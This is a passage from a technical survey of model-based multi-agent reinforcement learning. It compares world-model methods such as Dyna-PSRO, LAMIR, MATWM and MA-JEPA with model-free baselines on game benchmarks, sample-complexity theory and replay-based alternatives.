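| Goofspiel 13, MMD | 49.0% | 48.6% | 48.9% |

In Battleship, the win-rate advantage shrank as real play accumulated. Holeček and Lisý conclude that a world model mainly helps in the early and middle parts of training, and that ordinary methods gradually catch up. The NashConv results support this for RNaD, where the gap fell from 0.217 to 0.142 and then disappeared. But for MMD the gap grew from 0.097 to 0.205, so not every benefit of the model faded as the win-rate advantage shrank.

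The two measures diverge more sharply in Goofspiel 13. RNaD with and without the model tied in direct play at all three checkpoints, so win rates show no benefit from the model. But at the end of training, the best-response search found a NashConv of 0.168 with the model and 0.356 without it.

In Battleship, at 30,000 minibatches, RNaD with the model beat all four other methods in direct play but was the second most exploitable of the five. MMD lost to every other method but was harder to exploit than RNaD with the model. MMD with the model was the hardest to exploit, although it won only 38.5% of its games against RNaD with the model.

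A win rate measures play against one opponent, who may never discover a policy's weaknesses. The best-response search trains an opponent to find them. For a cyber-defence program, exploitability is probably more relevant than win rate, because attackers can study the defender and adapt. A program that will only face a known group of opponents could reasonably be judged by its win rate against them.

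The best-response search can also miss weaknesses. Holeček and Lisý found that, for two of the 10 Goofspiel 13 policies trained by RNaD with the model, the average trained opponent did worse against the policy than the policy did against itself. Taking the best of the 10 opponents instead of the average avoided this problem, but some of the low NashConv may still reflect how hard it is to learn a good response in the time allowed.

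### Search with learned models

World models can also improve a policy's choices through search. Dyna-PSRO searches only during training, but two other systems also search when they play.

In 2025, Li, Lanctot and colleagues introduced Generative Best Response (GenBR) in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models*. GenBR uses tree search to train responses in PSRO. A learned model predicts the hidden part of the current situation, such as another negotiator's private preferences. The search samples one of these predictions, plays forward from it, and repeats this many times before choosing an action. It plays forward using the game's actual rules, so GenBR doesn't have to learn them.

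Li and colleagues tested GenBR in Deal or No Deal, where two players negotiate over how to divide a set of books, hats and basketballs. The game has about 10¹³ possible situations for the first player. The researchers trained responses to three opponents, with 30 seeds each, and compared GenBR with DQN, a standard algorithm that doesn't search.

Search reached high returns in far fewer training episodes than DQN. After 20,000 episodes against an opponent trained through DQN self-play, DQN still did worse than even a search that guessed preferences at random. GenBR's learned guesses were about as useful as random ones at first, but later did about as well as samples from the exact probabilities.

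These results do not directly measure a saving in real experience, because the count of training episodes leaves out the moves that GenBR tries during search, which need the real rules or a simulator. If every call to the simulator required substantial resources, the saving could shrink or disappear.

Li and colleagues also paid people to negotiate with five trained agents, four of which used search. The agent selected for fairness and its human partners earned an average of 6.69 points each, compared with 6.93 when people negotiated with each other. The DQN agent, which did not search, had the highest individual return of the five agents, 6.50. The two search agents selected for competitive strength earned 5.49 and 5.54. The agents had different objectives, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of search, but it shows that strong results against other programs do not necessarily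 carry over to people.

*Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) presents LAMIR, a system that also learns the rules and searches entirely inside its learned model when it plays. Sound search is difficult in a game with hidden information because it must consider more than the player's own situation. If a poker player's search included only the hand it held, the simulated opponent would respond as if it could see that hand. The search has to cover every hand that either player might hold, given what both of them know.

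In a large game, this can mean more than 10¹⁸ possible states. LAMIR makes the search manageable in four steps:

1. It sorts each player's possible situations into a limited number of groups, L. Situations go together if they are similar in some chosen way, for example if they allow the same actions or if a trained policy would play them alike.
2. For each pair of groups and each joint action, the model predicts the next pair of groups, the reward and whether the game ends.
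3. A solver finds strategies for both players in this smaller game. It looks a limited number of moves ahead and uses learned values for what follows.
4. The player acts according to the strategy for the group that contains its real situation.

Each pair of groups needs its own branch, so doubling L makes the search about four times as large. A smaller L makes the search faster but may group situations that call for different play.

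In two games small enough for exploitability to be measured exactly, LAMIR was less exploitable than RNaD trained on the same number of games, provided L was large enough. In five-card Goofspiel, when the model could represent every situation separately, most of the remaining exploitability came from errors in predicted rewards.

For larger versions of Goofspiel, Kubíček and Lisý trained both systems on 3 million games and had them play each other. The table shows LAMIR's win rate with two ways of grouping situations.

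| Situations grouped by | 10 cards | 13 cards | 15 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal actions | 54.5% | 60.7% | 80.5% |
| RNaD's strategy | 61.6% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

LAMIR won more often than it lost in every case, although neither way of grouping was consistently better. The systems trained on equal amounts of real play, so the gain was stronger play from the same amount of real experience, and it required extra computation at every move. These are also only head-to-head results against one algorithm, and NashDreamer's results in Goofspiel 13 show that win rate may be a poor indicator of exploitability in this game.

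LAMIR does not model chance events, so Kubíček and Lisý do not intend it for games like poker. They expect it would group situations badly in those games, no matter how large L is.

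## Real experience saved in cooperative tasks

In a fully cooperative task, all players share one reward, so teammates have no reason to lead each other into situations that the world model predicts badly, as a strong opponent might. The team can still exploit the model's errors by accident, especially for combinations of actions missing from the data, as in the traffic-control study. Researchers usually measure success by win rate or return. Low regret would be less informative here, because a team can play badly even when no player could improve the result by changing strategy alone.

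Teammates have to coordinate, and the model has to predict the result of their combined actions. Suppose two units each deal 5 points of damage per step and face two enemies with 10 points of health each. If both units attack the left enemy, it dies in one step. If they attack different enemies, both enemies survive and fire back. Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt (2026) point out in *MA-JEPA* that a model given only one unit's action cannot fully predict such outcomes. A model given every unit's action can, but large teams make its task much harder because 20 players with three actions each have about 3.5 billion joint actions.

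Most of the evidence comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of battles in the video game StarCraft II. A separate policy controls each unit and acts only on what that unit can observe. The game's built-in AI controls the enemy army and never learns, so a world model can treat the enemy's behavior as part of the game's rules. The names of the battles, or maps, often describe the two armies. For example, 3s_vs_5z has three Stalkers against five Zealots.

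### MBVD, MAMBA and MARIE

*Mingling Foresight with Imagination* (2022) introduced MBVD, which predicts several steps ahead and uses the predicted states to improve its estimate of the current state's value. In later tests by Deihim and colleagues, MBVD won an average of 17.3% of battles, a lower average than two of the three model-free methods they tested. Adding a world model evidently doesn't always reduce the amount of real experience needed.

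*Scalable Multi-Agent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Egorov and Shpilman, 2022) presented MAMBA, in which each player keeps its own copy of the world model and updates it with messages from its teammates. A message contains the sender's last action and a 160-bit description of its state. The players still need these messages after training, so they cannot act independently.

Egorov and Shpilman also tested MAMBA on Flatland, where several trains must reach their destinations on a shared rail network without colliding. With five trains, MAMBA performed well after 300,000 real steps, while the model-free winner of a 2020 competition needed more. The advantage was smaller with 10 trains, and with 15, the model-free method needed fewer real steps than MAMBA. Egorov and Shpilman suspect that the harder task needs a more expressive model and more data to train it.

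*Decentralized Transformers with Centralized Aggregation are Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent World Models* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduces MARIE, a system designed to keep the world model small as teams grow. One shared network predicts each player's next observation separately. Another network first combines all the players' observations and actions into a summary for each player, so the predictions can take teammates into account. MARIE performed similarly to a version that predicted everything jointly when there were two players, but with more than three, the joint version needed much more real play. The joint version also had at least four times as many parameters and took over twice as long to train.

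### How MATWM trains a team

MATWM goes further than MARIE and predicts each player's future from that player's own information. Deihim and colleagues generate planned experience for one player as follows:

1. The world model processes eight steps of the player's recorded observations and actions.
2. The teammate predictor estimates the probability of each action that each teammate might take next.
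3. The policy receives these probabilities along with the player's own state, and chooses an action.
4. The world model predicts the player's next state and reward, whether the game continues and, in SMAC, which actions will be legal.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for up to 16 steps.

The policy and its value function receive the predicted teammate actions, but the part of the model that predicts the next state does not, so it has to learn the teammates' usual effects from the player's own history. AORPO instead uses its opponent models' actions to determine what happens next in a rollout.

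Each player trains in its own planned trajectory, and the trajectories soon diverge. In the example with two enemies, suppose each unit attacks the left enemy half the time. Player 1 attacks it, and the model randomly predicts that player 2 did the same and the enemy died. Player 2's trajectory can start from the same moment and continue with the enemy alive. Player 2 might then attack it again, which would make no sense in player 1's trajectory, where the enemy is dead. Deihim and colleagues therefore can't copy actions between trajectories or train one value function on everyone's states. The teammate predictor avoids the problem by estimating what player 2 would do in player 1's situation.

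MATWM favors recent data only when training the world model. A recorded step's weight is multiplied by 0.9998 with each newer step, so it halves about every 3,500 steps. MATWM samples the starting points for planned trajectories uniformly from all stored steps.

The shared model's input also has to identify which player took each action. If each player has three actions, MATWM numbers the first player's actions 0 to 2, the second player's 3 to 5, and so on.

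MATWM requires a great deal of computation. After 1,000 steps of random play, it updates the world model and the policies after every real step. Each policy update uses 512 planned trajectories of 16 steps, or 8,192 planned steps for each real one. With larger teams, it uses more trajectories but makes them shorter. A run of 50,000 real steps therefore involves about 400 million planned steps.

### Results after 50,000 real steps

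Deihim and colleagues compared MATWM with the three earlier world-model systems and three model-free methods (MAPPO, QMIX and QPLEX) on 12 SMAC maps. MAPPO is a version of PPO for teams. QMIX and QPLEX estimate the value of each player's actions and combine the estimates into a value for the team. The table gives the median percentage of battles won over four random seeds, and its last column shows the best of the three model-free results.

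| Map | Real steps | MATWM | MARIE | MAMBA | Best model-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2m_vs_1z | 50,000 | 98 | 95 | 91 | 70 |
| 2s_vs_1sc | 50,000 | 96 | 90 | 80 | 18 |
| 2s3z | 50,000 | 80 | 71 | 68 | 36 |
| 3m | 50,000 | 83 | 78 | 68 | 61 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 50,000 | 87 | 85 | 77 | 0 |
| 3s_vs_4z | 50,000 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8m | 50,000 | 67 | 72 | 68 | 60 |
| MMM | 50,000 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| so_many_baneling | 50,000 | 86 | 73 | 66 | 52 |
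| 3s_vs_5z | 200,000 | 64 | 66 | 6 | 0 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 200,000 | 7 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 200,000 | 46 | 40 | 14 | 0 |

MATWM had the highest win rate on nine maps and MARIE on the other three. Their averages were close, at 61.1% and 57.1%, and on many maps the difference between them was small compared with the variation between seeds. On 3s_vs_3z, for example, the medians differed by 2 points, but both had standard deviations of about 20. Both had a much clearer advantage over the model-free methods, the best of which averaged 24.3%. MATWM still lost most of its battles on four of the maps.

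The other tests used image observations and compared MATWM only with model-free methods, now including a fourth called MAA2C. MATWM had the highest median return in all three tasks from the PettingZoo collection and all seven from Melting Pot. In Pistonball, where 20 players move a ball by raising and lowering pistons, it scored 92.6 and the best model-free method 8.4. The closest contest was a Melting Pot mining task, with scores of 19.0 and 9.5. (Some Melting Pot tasks, such as Chicken, mix shared and opposed interests, so a high average return does not rule out regret.)

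Each real step in Pistonball produces a separate transition for each of its many players, so 50,000 steps give MATWM's shared world model a million examples. A larger team can therefore provide more data, though it also gives the model more to predict.

### Which parts of MATWM matter

Deihim and colleagues also removed three parts of MATWM, one at a time. The last three columns of the table show how much the result changed without each part. The StarCraft results are win rates, and the others are returns.

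| Task | Full system | Without teammate predictor | Without preference for recent data | Without separate action numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 83.0 | −18.0 | −9.0 | +1.0 |
| 8m | 65.0 | −65.0 | −13.0 | −2.0 |
| so_many_baneling | 74.0 | −74.0 | −15.0 | −4.0 |
| Cooperative Pong | 54.5 | +1.8 | −2.4 | −16.1 |
| Pistonball | 92.6 | −2.3 | −7.5 | −4.2 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 146.8 | −16.8 | −13.3 | −11.1 |
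| Pure Coordination | 6.8 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.3 |

The teammate predictor was essential in 8m and so_many_baneling but made little difference in Pistonball, which has many more players. The need for it seems to depend more on how closely players must coordinate than on how many there are. In Cooperative Pong, each player mainly has to follow the ball, and Deihim and colleagues suggest that predictions about the teammate may only be a distraction.

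The smaller effects are less certain. The full system won 74% of battles on so_many_baneling in this test but 86% in the main results. This 12-point difference is almost as large as the 15-point drop from removing the preference for recent data.

### Newer systems for StarCraft

Several systems from 2026 try to combine joint prediction with policies that act on local information. In *Dreamer-CPC*, each player has its own world model and learns from both messages and its own observations. *Dreaming Of Others* instead adds a model of the teammates to the latent space. DMAWM, from *Learning Disentangled Multi-Agent World Model for Decentralized Control*, has a separate module for each player and a shared module for how the players affect one another. The shared module learns to generate the same kind of separate states that the players' modules produce in real play.

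MA-JEPA uses all the players' states and actions to predict a compact encoding of each player's next observation, without reconstructing the observation. The player's own network then processes the predicted encoding as it would a real one. The policy therefore trains on the kind of state it will have when it plays alone, and the joint part of the model is not needed after training.

Kaplowitz and colleagues compared MA-JEPA with DMAWM and three model-free methods: MAPPO, QMIX and MAT. The table shows mean win rates over up to three seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

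| Map | Real steps | MA-JEPA | DMAWM | Best model-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 100,000 | 97.3 (2.5) | 95.7 (5.9) | 100.0 (0.0) |
| 2s3z | 100,000 | 78.7 (14.5) | 88.0 (7.0) | 31.3 (24.5) |
| 8m | 100,000 | 92.0 (1.0) | 92.0 (4.6) | 83.0 (10.1) |
| MMM | 100,000 | 91.0 (3.0) | 90.0 (4.6) | 20.7 (17.0) |
| so_many_baneling | 100,000 | 95.0 (6.1) | 99.5 (0.7) | 77.0 (7.2) |
| 3s_vs_4z | 100,000 | 74.0 (7.5) | 95.7 (2.3) | 0.0 (0.0) |
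| 2c_vs_64zg | 200,000 | 78.3 (9.5) | 75.3 (8.9) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| corridor | 400,000 | 66.0 (3.5) | 50.0 (44.9) | 0.0 (0.0) |

World models have improved considerably on some of the hard maps. In the earlier tests on 2c_vs_64zg, MATWM won only 7% of battles and MARIE won 14% after the same amount of real play. The comparison is approximate because the two groups used different versions of StarCraft II.

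MA-JEPA fell furthest behind DMAWM on 3s_vs_4z, where the units have to hit the enemy, retreat and repeat. Kaplowitz and colleagues suspect this sequence may be too long for their five-step rollouts, but rollout length can't be the whole explanation, because DMAWM won 95.7% of the time with four-step rollouts.

### Equal real play, unequal training

The comparisons include the data used to train the world models. In both MATWM and MA-JEPA, the model learns during the run from real steps, and the budget counts only these steps, not planned ones.

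The methods differ much more in their number of updates. In Kaplowitz and colleagues' tests, MAPPO collected 3,200 real transitions before each round of training, then passed over them 5 or 15 times. Over 100,000 steps, that comes to fewer than 500 updates. MATWM makes about 49,000 policy updates with half as much real play. Some of its advantage over model-free methods could come from these extra updates.

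The baseline settings also suited longer runs. QMIX chose every action at random at first and reduced the random share to 5% over 100,000 steps. On six of the eight maps, training ended at 100,000 steps, so more than half of the actions were random. Deihim and colleagues took the baseline settings from other papers and did not tune them for runs of 50,000 steps. The comparisons show how standard model-free methods perform with little data, but versions designed for little data might do better.

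Even the world-model systems differ in how much they train. MATWM updates its networks more often than MARIE or MAMBA. Deihim and colleagues expect this to improve its efficiency, but their ablations don't test whether it does.

### What happens with more real play

Comparing methods at a single small budget can exaggerate how much real experience one saves. On 2s_vs_1sc, MAPPO won 18% of battles after 50,000 steps, while MATWM won 96%. After 100,000 steps, MAPPO won 100% in tests by both Zhang and colleagues and Kaplowitz and colleagues, so it needed at most about twice as much real play to match MATWM. Deihim and colleagues chose 50,000 steps because several methods already reached 100% on some maps with the usual 100,000. The smaller budget separates the methods better but ends the comparison before the slower ones can catch up.

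The tests can't measure how much real play the model saves when the model-free methods never win. Egorov and Shpilman say that MAPPO can solve every SMAC map with enough data. For PettingZoo, Deihim and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that model-free methods would need nearly a million steps or more to match MATWM. MATWM would then need about a twentieth as much real play, but this estimate comes from comparing separate studies.

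Results from much longer runs are mixed. *Multi-Agent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Joint State-Action Learned Embeddings* (Wang and Meger, 2026) presents MMSA, which extends QMIX. Its world model learns a combined representation of states and actions by training to predict the next state. MMSA predicts three steps ahead and gives the predicted states to the network that combines the players' values, as extra information for estimating the team's value, much as in MBVD.

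On SMACv2, a version of SMAC with random starting positions and armies, MMSA improved more slowly than the model-free baselines at first. After 5 million steps, it tied with the best of them, HPN-QMIX, at an average win rate of 81%, so it showed no saving in real experience over that baseline. The world model still mattered within MMSA's design, since removing it limited the win rate to about 50% in a 3-million-step test.

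MMSA stayed ahead of QMIX on other tasks. After 7 million steps of simulated robot control, its average return was 36.94, compared with 28.69 for QMIX. After 2 million steps of a food-gathering game, MMSA scored 0.80 and QMIX scored 0.42. Wang and Meger also found that predicting three steps ahead worked better than predicting one, two or 10, and they attribute the drop at 10 to compounding error.

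### Multiplayer video models

Video world models can now generate games with several players at once, including Minecraft, DOOM and the Rocket League matches described earlier. Hu and colleagues name policy training as one use for world models, but they only design and evaluate their Rocket League model and do not report training a policy inside it. Their review of other multiplayer video models describes no such policy either, although it includes single-player agents trained inside video models.

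The Rocket League model would also be an inefficient way to save real experience. It was trained on 10,000 hours of recorded matches, or 720 million frames at 20 frames per second, so many policies would have to be trained in the model to justify collecting that much play. The model generates 20 frames per second on one high-end GPU, with four players' views in each frame. At that speed, generating 400 million planned steps, as in a MATWM run, would take about two months even if every player's view counted as a separate step. Generating many matches at once could reduce this time.

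## What theory and model-free alternatives say about the saving

A world model's only information about a game comes from the real play it was trained on and whatever its designers built in, so it can reduce the real play needed only by making better use of the same records. Theorists have worked out how many samples this takes in small games, and other researchers have looked for ways to reuse recorded games without a world model.

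### Estimating a game and then solving it

The simplest way to use a model is the plug-in method, which has two steps:

1. For every state and every joint action, draw N samples of the next state from a simulator. The observed frequencies become the model's probabilities.
2. Solve the resulting game as if these probabilities were exact.

If a joint action leads to a new apple in 37 of 100 samples, the model gives this outcome a probability of 0.37. The standard error is about 0.048, and reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many samples.

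Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, analysed this method for two-player zero-sum games in which both players see the full state. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total number of samples it needs is

S·A·B / [(1 − γ)³·ε²],

where S is the number of states, A and B are the two players' numbers of actions, and ε is the most that either player can still gain by switching. Every method needs at least

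S·(A + B) / [(1 − γ)³·ε²].

The plug-in method therefore uses samples nearly as efficiently as possible as the number of states, the horizon or the required accuracy grows, but not as the number of actions grows. If each player has eight actions, A·B is 64 and A + B is 16, which differ by a factor of four. With 100 actions each, the factor is 50.

The difference arises because the plug-in method samples every joint action equally often. A player only needs to know how its own actions do against the opponent's current strategy, so a method that adapts its sampling can ignore many joint actions. To do this, it must know the rewards while it samples. If the rewards become known only afterwards, any joint action might matter, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can then avoid the factor A·B. The advantage of sampling without the rewards is that the same samples can serve several reward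 functions.

For a single agent, the theory gives a clearer reason to expect a saving. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that model-based methods can learn from the fewest samples possible, while standard Q-learning needs about 1 / (1 − γ) times as many, or 100 times as many when γ is 0.99. More elaborate versions of Q-learning can also reach the minimum at some levels of accuracy, so a model isn't the only way to get this saving.

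### Exploring without a simulator that starts anywhere

The plug-in method assumes that the learner can ask for a sample from any state, but in most games it has to reach that state through play. Nash-VI, introduced in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021), removes this assumption. Before each episode, it plans in its current estimate of the game, adding a bonus for joint actions it has rarely tried. It then plays the resulting policy and updates its counts. The bonus has the same purpose as the one in Sutton's maze.

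For games of H steps, Nash-VI needs about H³·S·A·B/ε² episodes. The lower bound is H³·S·(A + B)/ε², which differs only in having A + B in place of A·B, so exploration adds no further gap. Liu and colleagues compare this with Nash V-learning, a model-free method that needs about H⁶·S·(A + B)/ε² episodes. The table omits the shared factor S/ε² and assumes eight actions per player.

| Steps per game | Nash-VI (model-based) | Nash V-learning (model-free) | Lower bound |
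|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 64,000 | 16,000,000 | 16,000 |

These figures are theoretical guarantees, not measurements, and a better analysis could lower the model-free ones. They suggest that a model is most useful in long games with few joint actions. Nash V-learning also returns a complicated mixture of policies that is awkward to store and play, while Nash-VI returns a single policy.

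A related algorithm, VI-Zero, explores without rewards and can then solve many games that share transition rules. Its bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of games, which triples when the number of games goes from 10 to 1,000. In PSRO, the coplayers change instead of the rewards, but PSRO can reuse a model of all the joint actions in the same way.

### The cost of many players

Each added player multiplies the number of joint actions. With eight actions each, as in Harvest:

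| Players | Joint actions in each state | Individual actions, added together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 16 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 40 |
| 10 | 1,073,741,824 | 80 |

At a single sample for each joint action, ten players would need more than a billion samples for every state.

Subramanian and colleagues give sample bounds for general-sum games with any number of players by combining their approximate-game theorem with limits on the error of estimated probabilities. Suppose two players have eight actions each, the game has 1,000 states, rewards are between 0 and 1, and the discount is 0.9. Their simpler bound then requires about 25 million samples of each joint action in each state, or 1.6 trillion in total, to be 95% sure that no player can gain more than a tenth of the possible range. Their finer bound has an unspecified constant of at least 64, which makes the total at least 79 billion.

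With ten players, the simpler bound requires only 2.2 times as many samples of each joint action, but there are 17 million times as many joint actions. Subramanian and colleagues also assume that a central planner solves the estimated game and gives every player its part of the same equilibrium. If the players solved it separately, they might choose parts of different equilibria.

A model-based method can avoid needing samples of every joint action. Chen and colleagues describe Q-FTRL, which directs its sampling separately for each player. The number of samples it needs grows with the sum of the players' actions, shown in the last column of the table. For two-player zero-sum games, it finds an approximate Nash equilibrium with the fewest samples possible, up to logarithmic factors. For general-sum games, it finds a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker solution in which the players may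 coordinate their random choices and no player gains by deviating alone. The large number of samples needed with many players therefore comes from sampling every combination of actions equally, not from using a model.

### What the bounds leave out

These results treat a game as a table with a separate entry for each state and joint action. The learner has to sample every entry because it can't infer one from another. A neural network can generalise from the entries it has sampled. MATWM learned Pistonball, which has billions of joint actions, from 50,000 real steps, although sample counts for a table would suggest this was impossible.

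In other ways, the bounds are too favourable to neural models. Every entry in a table becomes accurate with enough samples, but a network can stay wrong however much data it receives, as NashDreamer's default model did about the cards in Leduc poker. The theory also assumes that players see the full state and that a solver can find an equilibrium of the estimated game. The theory explains why long horizons are a reason to use a model and many players are a reason not to, but it can't predict how many games a system such as Dyna-PSRO will need.

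### Replay as a model without prediction errors

The simplest alternative to a world model is experience replay, the reuse of stored transitions. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) argues that a replay buffer is a kind of model. Given a recorded state and action, it returns the next state and reward that occurred. A learned model that fitted the records perfectly would return the same ones, so training on its predictions from recorded states would be the same as replay. A learned model with errors should do no better when used this way, and it takes more computation.

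The argument applies only to recorded situations, because a replay buffer cannot return the result of an action that nobody took. This fits Holland and colleagues' Atari results, in which only the longer rollouts clearly beat further training on recorded data.

Learned models can also make training unstable in a way that uniform replay of whole episodes does not. Van Hasselt and colleagues give an example with two states and no rewards, so that the correct value of both is zero. The learner estimates the value of state 1 as w and of state 2 as 2w, and the discount is 0.99. Suppose that state 1 makes up 80% of the states used for training, but the model predicts that the next state is equally likely to be either one. The average update to w, divided by the learning rate, is

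0.8 × (0.99 × 1.5w − w) + 0.2 × 2 × (0.99 × 1.5w − 2w) ≈ +0.18w.

Each update therefore moves w further from zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, w is about six times as large after 100 updates. In a replay buffer where 80% of the states are state 1, about 80% of the recorded next states are also state 1. The average next value is then 1.2w, the update becomes about −0.17w, and the estimate shrinks to zero as it should. The mismatch between the states the learner trains on and those the model predicts causes the growth in w, so it can happen even with an accurate model.

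Van Hasselt and colleagues then compared the two approaches on 26 Atari games. SimPLe, a system that trains its policy only inside a learned model, had outperformed the replay-based algorithm Rainbow DQN after about 100,000 real interactions, but Rainbow's settings were meant for 50 million. Van Hasselt and colleagues changed Rainbow to train after every interaction instead of every fourth, start replaying after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000, and use rewards from 20 steps ahead instead of three. It then matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions and was about 25% ahead by 100,000. It scored higher on 17 of the 26 games. It used 3.2 million replayed transitions, while SimPLe used 15.2 million predicted ones. Much of the model's apparent saving had come from an unsuitable baseline, a concern that also applies to the StarCraft comparisons above.

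They expect a model to be more useful in two other roles. The first is search, which means looking ahead from the current state to choose an action. If the model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, the agent tries it and collects the real data that corrects the mistake. The second is backward planning, in which the model predicts what might have led to a recorded state. A bad prediction then changes the value of an imaginary state instead of a real one. In a small maze, deeper search helped, and backward planning learned faster than forward planning. In the Harvest experiments, however, search without a warm start cut the return by more than half.

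The replay argument is weaker in games, because the data in a buffer follows the true rules but can be badly out of date on how the other players act. In the NashDreamer tests, replay helped in the small games but not in the two largest.

One remedy is to give some recorded games more weight than others. In *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) reweight a fixed dataset to imitate different opponents. They then train a best response to each, keeping it away from actions missing from the data. The resulting policies were much less exploitable than those from earlier methods in matrix games, poker and board games. The method needs no world model, but the weights can become extreme in long games, as they did in Battleship.

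### One dataset for every player's response

*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) reuses games across players, whereas replay reuses a player's own games. In ordinary PSRO, each player's new response trains on its own set of real games. In joint experience best response (JBR), the players play one set of games using their current strategies, and every player's response trains on that set. If the set stays the same size, two players need half as many training games and ten players need a tenth.

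The difficulty, as with a world model's training data, is that the players' current strategies may never try the actions a better response needs. Bighashdel and colleagues tested several remedies:

- The conservative version lets a new response depart from the player's current strategy only where the data contains enough examples.
- Random exploration replaces a share δ of each player's actions with random ones while collecting data.
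- Targeted exploration replaces them with actions from the response that the player is currently training.
- The hybrid version returns to ordinary PSRO training every 10th or 30th round.

Each method ran for 100 rounds in two poker games. PSRO used 10,000 games per response, and JBR used 10,000 shared games per round. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game in which the shared data covered every situation, JBR without any remedy stayed close to PSRO. The table shows the results in Leduc poker. Its game counts include the games used to train responses but not those used to fill in the payoff table.

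| Method | Training games | NashConv |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO | 2 million | Lowest |
| JBR, no remedy | 1 million | Stopped improving early |
| Conservative | 1 million | Better than no remedy, but well short of PSRO |
| Random exploration, δ = 0.1 | 1 million | Moderately better than no remedy |
| Targeted exploration, δ = 0.5 | 1 million | Close to PSRO |
| Hybrid with targeted exploration, every 10th round | about 1.1 million | Level with PSRO |

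The conservative version did poorly even though the researchers chose the best threshold in every round, which would be impossible in practice. Random exploration helped only in small amounts, and above δ = 0.4 it was worse than using no remedy. Targeted exploration worked well over a wider range. Its data shows how each opponent is about to change, so a new response is partly prepared for the opponent's next policy. Bighashdel and colleagues think this is why targeted exploration improved faster than PSRO in the early rounds.

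Results were similar in three continuous games of chasing, pushing and deception. With half the training games, targeted exploration came close to PSRO, while JBR without a remedy fell behind. NashConv in these games is an estimate from trained opponents, and all the results come from three random seeds.

Exploration weakens the theoretical guarantee because it changes the opponents that a response is trained to beat. Bighashdel and colleagues bound each player's regret by ε + 2Rδ, where ε is the error in the trained response and R is the range of possible payoffs. At the best exploration setting, δ = 0.5, the second term alone equals R, which is already the largest possible regret, so the bound guarantees nothing.

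The bound also looks too low for games with several decisions, because the proof treats a change of δ at each decision as a change of δ in the whole strategy. With δ = 0.1 and four decisions, the chance of at least one exploratory action is 34%, so the second term would be about 0.69R instead of 0.2R.

JBR is partly model-based. In the poker games, it counts the transitions in the shared data and solves the resulting single-player problem, which makes it a plug-in method that can't sample every joint action at will. The responses train directly on recorded play only in the continuous games. Dyna-PSRO also shares data between players, because one world model learns from everyone's games. The experiments don't compare the two methods, so they don't show how much of Dyna-PSRO's saving could come from sharing data alone.

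### When Dyna-style training loses to its own base

Some of the strongest evidence that the saving isn't automatic comes from single-agent control. MBPO, the method that introduced branched rollouts, trains its policy with the model-free algorithm Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), and without the model-generated experience it is just SAC. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) compared the two on two standard benchmarks that use the same physics engine. MBPO learned faster than SAC in six OpenAI Gym tasks, but in 15 DeepMind Control Suite tasks it matched SAC at best, and in six of those it never improved on a random policy. ALM, another Dyna-style method with a different base algorithm, also failed where its base algorithm succeeded.

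Compounding error could not have caused MBPO's failures, because these rollouts were only one step long. The model's predictions were often poor even on its own training data. Its error settled well below 25% in the Gym tasks, but above 25% in the tasks where MBPO failed and above 100% in two tasks with a hopping robot. Increasing the share of model-generated experience lowered the returns.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then replaced the learned model with the real simulator, so that every prediction was correct. MBPO now learned something in the tasks where it had failed, but in four of the six tasks it still did not consistently beat SAC. This may be partly because MBPO makes 20 updates for every real step, while SAC makes one, and many updates on limited data can leave a network less able to learn. Periodically resetting the policy and value networks helped MBPO in some tasks, but it helped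 SAC too, and SAC with resets was better in most of them.

A year later, the same researchers found two faults in how MBPO trains its model (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*). They traced one to the different scales of states and rewards. Suppose that a state variable changes by 10 and the reward is 0.5. With a squared-error loss, a 10% error in the state adds 1 to the loss, while predicting a reward of zero adds only 0.25. Training therefore concentrates on the state. In a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, the predicted rewards stayed near zero. Transitions generated by the model made up 95% of the training data, so the policy learned that no action earned much reward.

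The other fault was that the model predicted the change in the state instead of the next state. This usually makes learning easier, but here it made the predictions much more uncertain. Putting states and rewards on a common scale and predicting the next state directly let MBPO beat SAC in five of the seven tasks where it had previously failed (the later paper counts seven failures instead of six), without losing its advantage in Gym. Neither change was enough alone. The two hopping tasks remained unsolved, partly because a contact sensor produces sudden jumps that the model represents badly.

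This success makes the result of the earlier test with the real simulator harder to explain, since the simulator's predictions are perfect and have neither fault. The two experiments used different sets of tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

On the standing task, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two methods that filter out uncertain predictions, including the one from *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*. Both failed until they received the same repair, because discarding bad predictions does not supply the rewards that the model never learned.

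Games have similar scaling problems. NashDreamer, for example, was slow to learn rewards in five-card Goofspiel. But DreamerV3, on which NashDreamer is based, was among the most sample-efficient methods in the same Control Suite, so the control results don't rule out every use of planned experience.

### When a model earns its computing cost

Suppose that the best model-free method needs N₁ real games, a method with a world model needs N₂, and each real game costs r. If C is the additional cost of training the model and generating planned games, the model pays for itself when

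(N₁ − N₂)·r > C.

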